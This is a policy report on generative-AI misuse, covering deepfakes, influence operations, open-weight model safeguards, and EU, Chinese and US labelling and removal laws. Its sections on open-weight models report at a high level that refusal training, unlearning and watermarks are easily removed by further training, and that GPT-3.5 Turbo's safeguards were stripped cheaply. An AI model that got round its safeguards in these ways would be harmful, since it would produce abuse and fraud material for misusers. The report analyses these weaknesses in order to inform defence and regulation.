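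Platforms can use separate classifiers to look for abuse images that nobody has listed. Sexton considers these increasingly effective but gives no error rates. If a classifier wrongly flags a family's beach photograph, a parent could lose their account or face a police inquiry. Sexton wants human oversight and a way for people to challenge false positives.

### Encrypted messages and victims' reports

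In an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message. The company can still limit how many people an account contacts, and the app can count forwards without revealing the message's contents. But the company's servers receive pictures only in encrypted form, so they can't compute useful hashes of them.

The app could instead check the picture on the sender's phone before encrypting it. Sexton argues that detection technology doesn't break encryption and can't be used for mass surveillance. The first claim holds for a check on the phone only in the sense that the message stays encrypted on its way to the recipient. The second depends on who controls the list of hashes, because the same software could look for a banned political cartoon if someone added its hash. The law can also be an obstacle. In June 2026, Sexton wrote that companies in the EU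 lacked a clear legal framework for voluntary detection in private messaging.

Reports from users are especially valuable on encrypted services because the recipient can always read the message. If a parent reports the school-trip recording and includes a copy, the messaging service can act against the sender, but by then at least one parent has heard it and others may already have paid.

A victim's report also establishes that an adult shown in a sexual deepfake did not consent to it, which filters can't determine. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper by the UK's communications regulator, points out that such a video can harm its victim even when viewers know it is fake. Labelling the video as fake therefore does little for the victim, who needs the platform to remove it and keep its hash to block further uploads there.

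Platforms rarely remove material before anyone has seen it. Ofcom cites a campaign group's estimate that the most popular deepfake sites held over 276,000 non-consensual sexual videos with more than 4.2 billion views, an average of about 15,000 each. These sites exist to show this material, so they have little reason to act on reports. A mainstream platform that responds quickly can remove the copies on its own service, but not the original hosted elsewhere.

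### Paid influencers and fake journalists

Political operators have also found ways to reach people without breaking platforms' limits. Daepp and colleagues spoke to 72 people in 55 interviews around the 2024 national elections in Taiwan and India. They included fact-checkers, journalists and officials and, in India, influencers, political consultants and others who made the content. Political campaigns got around group-size limits and bot detection by hiring influencers, writing to voters directly on encrypted services, and paying for posts from content farms, which build online audiences to earn advertising money or sell access to them. Bot detection is unlikely to flag an influencer whose followers are real.

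The same campaigns used few deceptive deepfakes, although fact-checkers in both places had expected many. The researchers attribute this largely to legal and reputational risk. Taiwan had made sharing deepfakes of candidates a crime punishable by prison. Indian creators, wary of defamation charges, often made their use of AI obvious. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team had deliberately made a candidate's picture look cartoonish, and that supporters still got the message. Sexual deepfakes and fraudulent advertisements did spread widely in both places. The same risks hardly deter scammers, who are already breaking the law and have no public reputation to lose.

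This evidence describes what participants saw and how they explained it, but doesn't include a count of posts. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan, and Indian creators had reason to present themselves as careful. Still, their account fits what OpenAI found two years later.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers an Iranian and a Russian influence campaign. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these attracted few likes, views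 or replies.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A member of the European Parliament responded publicly to a Polish news report about one event. AI-generated material was a small part of this work. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused.

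OpenAI concluded that efforts to place stories in established outlets had reached more people than fake social media accounts. In both India and the Iranian campaign, operators did well when they reached people through a source those people already trusted. The comments may have failed because platforms limited their reach or because they were dull, and the engagement figures don't show which. Either way, a platform's limits on new accounts don't apply to an article that a real news site publishes under its own name. Editors have to catch such articles, and AI has made that harder. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

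### Proof that a user is a person

A platform could require proof of personhood (evidence that a human controls the account) before anyone posts. Stricter versions also check that the person has no other account on the platform. The mildest form is a puzzle that is hard for software. An ID check or face scan gives stronger evidence. In principle, a trusted organisation could also issue a credential that confirms someone is a unique person without telling the platform their name.

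A strict check means that someone who wants 1,000 accounts needs 1,000 people, so the rule works best against large networks run by a few operators. It would do little against the campaigns that reached the most people. Paid influencers are real people who could pass the check, as could the researchers the Russians hired. The Iranian operators would have needed only seven willing people to pass it on behalf of their seven invented journalists. Where labour is as cheap as it was for Indian campaigns, even a large network might remain affordable.

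AI also weakens some identity checks. Ferrara recounts that in January 2024, members of a Reddit community showed they could generate a fictional person and matching proof of identity. A platform that can't rely on photographs of documents would have to ask for something harder to fake, such as a live scan or an in-person appointment, and honest users would have to give up more privacy or time.

Identity checks on platforms do the most harm to people who need anonymity to speak, such as dissidents, whistleblowers and people hiding from violent former partners. A platform can hide their names from other users, but its records are as dangerous to them as those from an AI provider's identity checks. A credential that omits the user's name reduces that danger but lets its issuer decide who may post. A limit of one account per person would also stop a teacher from keeping a political account separate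 from the one pupils know about.

A lasting pseudonym may provide some of the same restraint. Daepp and colleagues found that reputation mattered to creators who had built a following under a consistent name, whether or not it was their real one. A platform could therefore let unverified users speak freely but limit how many strangers they can reach until their account has a history. It would need to be careful with badges for verified users, since Daepp and colleagues warn that easily obtained badges can help dishonest users spread content that breaks the rules.

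## Models that anyone can download

Unlike forwarding caps and hash lists, most safeguards closer to the model work only while a provider runs it. If the school-trip fraudster downloads an open-weight voice model and runs it at home, no company receives the script, so none can refuse it, count the recordings or close an account.

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, because they are part of the weights. But *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that a little further training can remove them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers easily got past these refusals.

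Most people who misuse open-weight models don't need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can do so and upload the modified model for everyone else. Tse works at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and wrote the framework with staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

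### What survives release

The table shows what happens to each kind of safeguard once the weights are public. Most of the assessments come from AISI and from Tse and colleagues.

| Measure | After release | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Lasts longest | Someone has to find the missing material and teach it to the model |
| Refusal training | Easy to remove | The ability is still in the weights |
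| Unlearning | Usually easy to undo | Many methods hide knowledge more than they delete it |
| Classifiers on prompts and outputs | Optional | They are separate programs, which a user can leave out |
| Watermark added during generation | Optional | The user controls the software that adds it |
| Provenance metadata | Optional | The user controls the software that writes it |
| Identity checks, rate limits and bans | Gone | The user needs no account |
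| Provider monitoring | Gone | The requests stay on the user's computer |
| Forwarding caps, hash matching and checks for coordinated accounts | Unaffected | They act on the file or the sender |
| Platform labels that rely on the generator's signals | Weaker | Fewer files contain a signal |

Optional safeguards still have some value. A company that builds a homework helper on an open-weight model has good reason to keep the classifier that came with it, and Tse and colleagues think such add-ons also deter unsophisticated misusers. A company that runs the model for paying customers can also bring back account checks, but a misuser can look for one that doesn't check.

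Filtering the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will stay without the information removed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can lack information and still relearn it quickly. The speed also depends on how the weights are arranged and on the order of training. The researchers constructed a model that, by their measures, contained none of the information, and then recovered the information in a single step. They built this example to prove a point, so it doesn't show that ordinary filtered models are so fragile. But a developer has to try retraining a model before claiming that the effect of filtering will last.

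Many developers discover a dangerous ability only when they test the finished model. *Selective Capability Removal* describes a search for a method that could remove such an ability at that stage, withstand later tampering and leave other skills intact. The researchers tested methods on harmless stand-ins, such as factual recall, and none met all three requirements. A developer who finds a dangerous ability this late may have to choose between retraining the model and keeping its weights private.

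### Sexual deepfakes and their supply chain

The clearest evidence on how these choices affect misuse comes from fake sexual images and videos of real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the supply chain behind them. Developers such as Alibaba and Stability AI release a model's weights, and sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face host the files. Hobbyists download them, train versions that specialise in sexual content and upload the results. Other people build these versions into apps that "undress" the person in a photograph for customers with no technical skill.

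The later stages involve far more people. In September 2023, 34 services that made such images had more than 24 million unique visitors. Civitai reported that in 2024 its users trained 446,000 adapters, which are small add-on files that teach a model a particular person, style or subject. Only a few companies develop capable video models or host the popular versions, so Kamachee and colleagues consider developers and hosts the bottlenecks.

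To see which models people used, the researchers took the ten open-weight families of video generators with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They counted search results for each on Reddit, on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. Alibaba's Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 86% of the results in Reddit forums for sexual content, compared with 40% in general forums. Wan alone accounted for 62% of the sexual models on Civitai and the archive, and 41% of the other models there.

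The researchers counted all sexual content because searching for non-consensual material would have been legally and ethically risky. They had to assume that non-consensual material is more common where sexual content is more common. Wan's position also partly reflects its overall popularity, since it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91% of the other videos.

Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, is a better test of whether a developer's choices matter. The company trained the first versions on loosely filtered web pictures, including pornography. It filtered out adult content for version 2, but after users complained, it appears to have allowed it again in the training data for the next model, SDXL.

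| Version | Sexual content in training data | Sexual models based on it on Civitai | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Yes | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Mostly filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 69 |

The fall from 37,075 to 186 exaggerates the effect of filtering, because people made few models of any kind from version 2. Based on the ratios, there were only about 930 non-sexual models for version 2, compared with about 76,000 for version 1. Even so, the ratio of sexual to non-sexual models fell by more than half. Some Reddit users said people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual content, and others complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Stability AI may therefore have lost customers because of filtering, which would explain why it changed course.

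A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is weak evidence that it filtered the data well. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on filtering sexual content from Wan's data, and Wan still became the most popular model for making such content. None of the ten developers reported testing whether their model could produce it after further training, although modified versions account for much of the misuse. Kamachee and colleagues also want developers to use unlearning, which is brittle but improving. With one method, an image generator resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images but could still learn from harmless ones.

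Keeping the weights private isn't enough to prevent misuse either. In January 2026, Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. But xAI could change Grok's behaviour, whereas Alibaba can't change the copies of Wan on other people's computers.

### What hosting sites can do

A hosting site can remove models built for abuse. In May 2025, Civitai banned models that recreate real people, under pressure from payment processors and new regulations. The news site 404 Media called the ban a major blow to the trade in non-consensual images. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, whose rules prohibit sexual content made without consent. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

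In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for words often associated with abusive models and found more than 29,000 results, most of them on Civitai. A suggestive name doesn't prove what a model does, so a site would have to examine the files, their descriptions and the sample pictures.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that removing models is still worthwhile despite re-uploads, because many people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the tools are hard to find. They compare this with film and music piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14% even though determined users could still find copies. The comparison is imperfect because one surviving model can power an app that makes fake images for thousands of customers. Removal will therefore hinder individuals looking for a model more than businesses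 that already have one.

Hosting sites can also require people to identify themselves and wait for approval before they download a model. This suits a model that a developer wants to share with vetted researchers but not the public. It works only as long as everyone who is approved keeps the files private, because a single leaked copy can spread without any check.

Another job for hosting sites is to make sure restrictions carry over to modified copies. Tse and colleagues report that modified models are often uploaded without the original terms. Researchers have developed ways to infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from. A site could run such a test on each upload and apply the original model's terms, even if the uploader had left them out. The check would have to be automatic, since Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models in 2025. A determined uploader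 can defeat these tests, but only with some effort.

### Licences and marks in the weights

The terms that get lost are usually licence terms, which let people use a model on condition that they avoid certain uses. Five of the ten video generators in Kamachee and colleagues' study had licences that mentioned non-consensual intimate images, but Wan's did not. Stability AI also released the first Stable Diffusion under a licence with usage terms, but the researchers consider those terms effectively unenforceable because the developer can't see what people do with the model.

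A licence is more useful against someone who can be identified and has money to lose. A company that sells an undressing app can lose its right to use the model, and a hosting site can cite the licence when it removes a version built for abuse. An anonymous user who makes pictures of a classmate at home faces little risk of the licence being enforced.

Some researchers are trying to build watermarks into a model's weights. A developer can train the model to favour green-list words without a separate program, so that its text contains the pattern whatever software runs it. Tse and colleagues warn that further training or direct edits to the weights can remove the watermark. It would therefore survive mainly in text from people who use the model without modifying it.

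Other marks identify the model rather than its output. If a developer suspects an app is using its model in breach of the licence, a fingerprint hidden in the weights can help prove that the app uses that model. This could support a complaint against the app's owner, but it wouldn't reveal who made a particular picture.

### How far open models trail

The value of a hosted model's safeguards depends partly on how soon people can download something equally capable. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier on a general index of ability. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

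The 93 days include 29 days after Moonshot published the weights, so the gap at publication was 64 days. For about two months, people could get that level of ability only from hosted models. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Other measurements give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores may overstate open models' abilities. In July 2026, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its later tests suggest the gap has broadly held. Barry reached a similar figure for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

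AISI regards the gap between the best hosted models and open models as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an unguarded equivalent. Attackers may turn to open models before these fully catch up, because open models can be much cheaper. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

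For some kinds of misuse, the gap between downloadable and hosted models has already closed. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small open-weight model on about 75 of one person's emails. Training such a model takes a few hours on a $1,200 graphics card. People judged more than half of the resulting emails genuine, even after being warned to be suspicious. A fraudster with a few years of a head teacher's newsletters could imitate the head teacher in the same way, and better safeguards on a stronger hosted model would not prevent it.

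### The dispute over release

The main argument for withholding weights is that nobody can undo a release. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version a skilled team could make of it, and to set a stricter limit on dangerous abilities than for a hosted model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may study open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, so a release could also weaken other companies' safeguards.

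*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access to open models may undermine the safety the restrictions are meant to protect. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people who can't get open models legally to turn to unofficial copies and foreign providers, where regulators see less. Countries without their own models would also become more dependent on a few foreign companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. A hospital elsewhere can download a small model and keep patients' records on its own computers.

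The argument about dependence is stronger than the one about displacement. As evidence that restrictions drive activity out of sight, Gomes cites the smuggling of AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. But the smuggling concerns hardware, and the survey covers workplace bans on tools that staff could still easily access. Neither shows what misusers would do if developers stopped publishing the weights of their most capable models.

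Gomes also points out that hosted models have the same weakness if the provider lets customers train them further. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way for less than $0.20. Providers therefore have good reason to check what customers do with such a service. Hosted models still differ from downloadable ones, because OpenAI could inspect the training data, close the account or withdraw the service.

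Gomes proposes building safeguards into the chips that run the models. Secure hardware could record large training runs and tie the most capable models to approved machines. But existing chips without these controls would remain in use for years, and the proposed rules would cover only training runs above a certain size. Removing a model's refusals would go unrecorded because, as Gomes acknowledges, it takes very little computing.

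Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened access more widely, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues recommend staged release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions, and lighter checks for models much less capable than the best closed ones. A delay helps most with hacking, because software makers can use the time to fix flaws. People whose photographs are already online have no comparable way to prepare for a model that makes fake nudes, so what the developer leaves out of the model matters more for that misuse than when it publishes the weights.

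## How laws divide the duties

Most of the safeguards described so far began as companies' own choices, but laws in the EU, China and the United States have since made some of them compulsory. Lawmakers can place each duty on whoever can act most cheaply, whoever profits from the misuse, or whoever a regulator can find and fine. These are often different parties. For example, the operator of an undressing app profits most from it but may be anonymous and abroad, while the app store that carries it is easier to find and fine.

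### Marking and disclosure in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system, usually for work. The European Commission's *Article 50* sets out the current text. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that they are AI-generated. Under Article 50(4), deployers must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake.

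If an advertising agency uses OpenAI's image generator to make a realistic picture of a mayor opening a bridge, OpenAI has to mark the file and the agency has to label the picture. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without any special tool, so the agency can't rely on OpenAI's mark.

The division of duties matches what each company knows. OpenAI can mark every picture at little cost, but it doesn't know where a picture will appear. Whether something counts as a deepfake depends partly on what its audience expects, and the agency knows whether the mayor's picture is going into a news bulletin or a comedy. If the work is obviously satirical or fictional, the agency can make the disclosure in a way that doesn't spoil it.

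Deployers have to disclose AI-written text only if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. Even then, they don't need a label if a person has reviewed the substance, not just the spelling, and someone holds editorial responsibility. So the news sites that published the Iranian operators' articles might not have had to label them, provided their editors had reviewed them properly.

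A company that builds an app on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is also a provider, so it has its own marking duty. This may help explain why Mistral marks everything its own assistant produces but lets API customers choose whether to mark their output. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media isn't a deployer, because the act excludes personal, non-professional use. They become a deployer if the activity regularly earns them money.

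### The code of practice and the grace period

The AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. It doesn't specify how much editing a mark must survive. In June 2026, the European Commission announced a voluntary code of practice that offers more practical guidance (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a layered approach to marking that includes digitally signed metadata.

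Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, and regulators will focus on whether they follow it. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and may get more requests for information. Breaking the marking or disclosure rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment, gave providers until 2 December to start marking output from systems already on the market before 2 August. An image generator launched in September had to mark its pictures immediately. Deployers got no extra time, so for four months an agency could have to label a deepfake made with an older generator whose provider did not yet have to mark it.

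### The ban on nudification apps

On the day the grace period ended, the EU began banning AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. In April, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch had supported adding intimate deepfakes to the act's prohibited practices. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) noted that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly addressed how such images spread on platforms.

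A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system whose purpose is to make this material. It also breaks the ban if it offers a general system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and that foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material without significant technical modification. This second rule applies even if the provider never intended the misuse.

The regulation's explanatory text lists measures that could count as safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and ways to report misuse. These cover much of the chain from training data to distribution. Lawmakers specified the result and let the provider, who knows the system best, choose where in the chain to act. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from producing the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that it will.

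Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. A designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for a furniture catalogue does not break it, nor does someone who generates a prohibited image by accident. Since the act excludes personal use from its definition of a deployer, this part of the ban probably doesn't cover a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, though the pupil may still have committed a crime under national law. The ban still applies to the app's provider.

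The ban doesn't cover cartoonish pictures or edits that make an existing intimate picture no more explicit, such as a new background. It also allows intimate images made with the consent of the person shown, but providers of systems intended for such images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

For open-weight models, responsibility depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If training an adapter on sexual images counts as one, Alibaba may not be responsible for what others have built on Wan, although anyone who offers the modified version as a service could be. Under the regulation, what corrections are reasonable also depends on the provider's release strategy, such as an open-source release.

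### The first day of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They appeared to have responded to the consent rule mainly by adding checkboxes and pop-up warnings that asked users to confirm they had permission.

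Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the picture didn't exist. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need to see how the sites process uploads, or need legal protection for tests that use real photographs donated for the purpose.

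Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but an authority has to be able to collect them. The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU, but this is hard to enforce against an anonymous website. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement.

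The Commission therefore also sent requests for information to companies it could reach. Its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of these apps. Mantzarlis found that the sites depended on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. Losing those services could harm a site even if it never pays a fine.

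*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises lawmakers for rushing the ban and for still allowing companies to export systems prohibited within the EU.

### Large platforms and training data

The Commission sent its requests under the Digital Services Act, which places the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the risks they create, take reasonable measures to reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. The act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one such measure. Platforms can choose other measures if they suit the risk better, so labelling can be uneven, as both Indicator and Rijsbosch and colleagues found.

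The act places more duties on very large platforms on the grounds that they can do more harm and can better afford to prevent it. Smaller hosting services must still let people report illegal material, but the act doesn't require any service to search everything its users post.

Some companies both provide AI and run platforms. When a chatbot is part of a very large platform, regulators start with the platform's risk assessment and audits under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate whether the chatbot breaks the AI Act. This arrangement avoids two sets of paperwork for one product, but it relies on two groups of officials sharing their findings.

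The AI Act's main training-data duty is disclosure. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight developers, to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. A summary could reveal that a developer used a dataset known to contain abuse images, but the duty to publish it doesn't require anyone to filter the data. Only the nudification ban puts pressure on developers to remove sexual images from training data, and only if their other safeguards aren't good enough.

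### China's labelling rules

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and apply to both the services that generate content and the platforms that distribute it. A generating service must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public. It must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata containing the service's name or code and a reference number for the content.

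A platform must then look for the hidden label. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the person posting the file declares that AI made it, the platform says that it may be AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI content. Viewers can therefore tell whether the platform found a record of AI generation or is guessing, which a single label would not show. App stores must also check an app's labelling arrangements before listing it.

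Platforms can easily read metadata, but many in the EU and the United States had little reason to do it consistently. The Chinese rules give platforms that reason. Chinese authorities can also enforce the rules on both generation services and platforms, because they already supervise both.

If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the service must explain that the user is now responsible for labelling it before providing the copy, and must keep a record for at least six months. Other Chinese rules require these services to verify users' real identities, so a reference number in a file could help investigators find the person who made it. Tracing people this way would help a victim of fraud, but it would also help an official find the author of a satirical video. Separate rules from 2023 require generation services to use training data from lawful sources.

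### A federal removal duty and California's marks

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, deals with one kind of harm and acts mainly at distribution. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. They must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

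The law relies on victims to complain, because only they know whether they consented, and on platforms to remove the posts, because only platforms can. It doesn't require platforms to look for intimate deepfakes before anyone complains. It also has no procedure for contesting the removal of an image, and a platform that deletes a lawful picture in good faith faces no liability. Under a 48-hour deadline, platforms will often find it safest to delete first, so someone could use a complaint to remove a picture they merely dislike. The act also doesn't require undressing apps to prevent misuse, as the EU's ban does.

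California's AI Transparency Act places its first duties on model providers. It covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users, and applies to images, video and audio but not text. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in their output, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free tool that detects their own disclosures. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled the hidden disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

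An amendment in October 2025 moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's, and extended the law to other companies. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check for standard provenance data, show users what they find and not knowingly remove it. Sites that host downloadable generators may not knowingly offer any that don't add the disclosures. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must let users include a similar record in what they capture.

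The later duties fill gaps in the first one. A generator's mark is useless if the platform removes it. A hosting site is easier to find than the thousands of people who download a model from it. Camera makers come last because they need time to design new hardware. Their records could help authenticate genuine photographs, which rules about AI output cannot do.

### Liability along the whole supply chain

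California reached this arrangement in stages. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a policy paper, had proposed giving everyone in the supply chain a duty at once. It recommended criminal penalties for people who make or spread deepfakes, and recommended making model developers, companies that offer models, and companies that rent out computing power liable for negligence. Under its proposal, a victim could also sue the person who made the deepfake.

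The paper argues that a few groups build capable generators, but billions of people can use them. If the law punishes only users, the police have to find offenders one at a time after the damage is done. The paper compares developers to makers of GPS chips, who must make the chips stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons. It compares model and computing providers to banks, which have to know their customers and watch for money laundering.

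*Combatting deepfakes* also identified a weakness in a 2023 British bill that targeted tools made with the intent to create intimate images. A site could claim it was meant for consenting adults, even if nearly all its customers used it on people who hadn't consented. The EU's later ban addresses this with its second rule, under which a foreseeable result and poor safeguards are enough for a violation.

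The 2024 proposal was much stricter than the EU's ban in other ways. Developers would have to show that users couldn't easily get around their safeguards, and providers would have to offer access through a channel they could close. An open-weight image generator could hardly meet either condition, so the plan would come close to banning such models. Developers of voice tools would also find it difficult to comply, since filtering can't stop a model that imitates ordinary speech from being useful for fraud.

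None of the laws described here adopted the proposed duty for companies that rent out computing power. Those companies are few and easy to regulate, but under such a duty they would have to inspect what their customers run. Someone making a single fake at home also doesn't need to rent computing power.

### The duties by layer

The table includes only the laws discussed above.

| Layer | EU | China | United States |
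|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers of general-purpose models publish a summary | Generation services use data from lawful sources | No duty in either law |
| Model | Providers mark output; systems that can make intimate deepfakes need adequate safeguards | Generation services add visible and hidden labels | California: large providers add hidden disclosures and offer a detector |
| Account | Professional users disclose deepfakes; no general identity check | Services verify identities; users declare AI content | Federal law punishes people who publish intimate deepfakes; no identity check |
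| Distribution | Very large platforms assess and reduce risks | Platforms read hidden labels and warn viewers; app stores check apps | Federal: platforms remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. California: large platforms show provenance data from 2027 |
| Cameras and phones | No duty | No duty | California: makers offer a record of origin from 2028 |

### People who mean to deceive

One objection to marking and disclosure laws is that honest people will follow them and people who mean to deceive won't. A fraudster who fakes a head teacher's voice for a school-trip scam won't disclose that the voice is synthetic, and anyone with an open-weight model can leave out the mark.

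The objection is much stronger against disclosure by users than against marking by providers. A provider has to mark the fraudster's recording whatever the fraudster intends, so a recording made with an ordinary commercial tool would carry a mark. But a small messaging service in the EU has no clear duty to check for the mark.

The AI Act also requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Under the Commission's guidelines, AI agents must be designed to disclose on whose behalf they act, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026). A romance scammer using a commercial agent would have to get around that disclosure, but one who builds a chatbot from an open model could leave it out.

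Fraud may therefore need rules that don't depend on marks. In *The enforced technical mandate*, Romero-Moreno (2026) contrasts the EU's approach, which has platforms manage broad risks, with the UK's Online Safety Act, which pushes them to detect fraud proactively. Romero-Moreno argues for verifying identities in advance, with biometric checks that keep no data, instead of moderating content afterwards. That could make it harder for fraudsters to open accounts, but it would place the burden on anonymous speakers that marking laws are supposed to avoid.

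Even marking laws can create those costs if officials write them carelessly. WITNESS, quoted by Techdirt, suggests that the likelier near-term danger is that a well-meaning regulator will require provenance records without understanding the consequences. California's law guards against part of this risk by barring generators' public detection tools from revealing personal data found in a file.

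## What the layers achieve together

Laws that put duties on generators, platforms and hosting sites alike are based on the assumption that one safeguard will catch what another misses. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, and it looks very effective in simple calculations.

Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts with hosted AI models. The providers' filters stop 90% of them, leaving 1,000. Account checks stop 80% of those, leaving 200. Messaging services stop half of the rest, so 100 attempts get through and the three safeguards together stop 99%.

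Now suppose that one fraudster in five runs an open-weight model at home. Their 2,000 attempts face no filter or account check, so only the messaging services can block them, and 1,000 get through. Of the other 8,000 attempts, 80 get through. In total, 1,080 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, or 10.8%, and more than nine in ten of those come from the fraudsters using open-weight models.

This affects which improvements are worth paying for. Filters that stopped 99% of attempts instead of 90% would reduce the total only from 1,080 to 1,008, while messaging services that stopped 75% instead of 50% would reduce it from 1,080 to 540.

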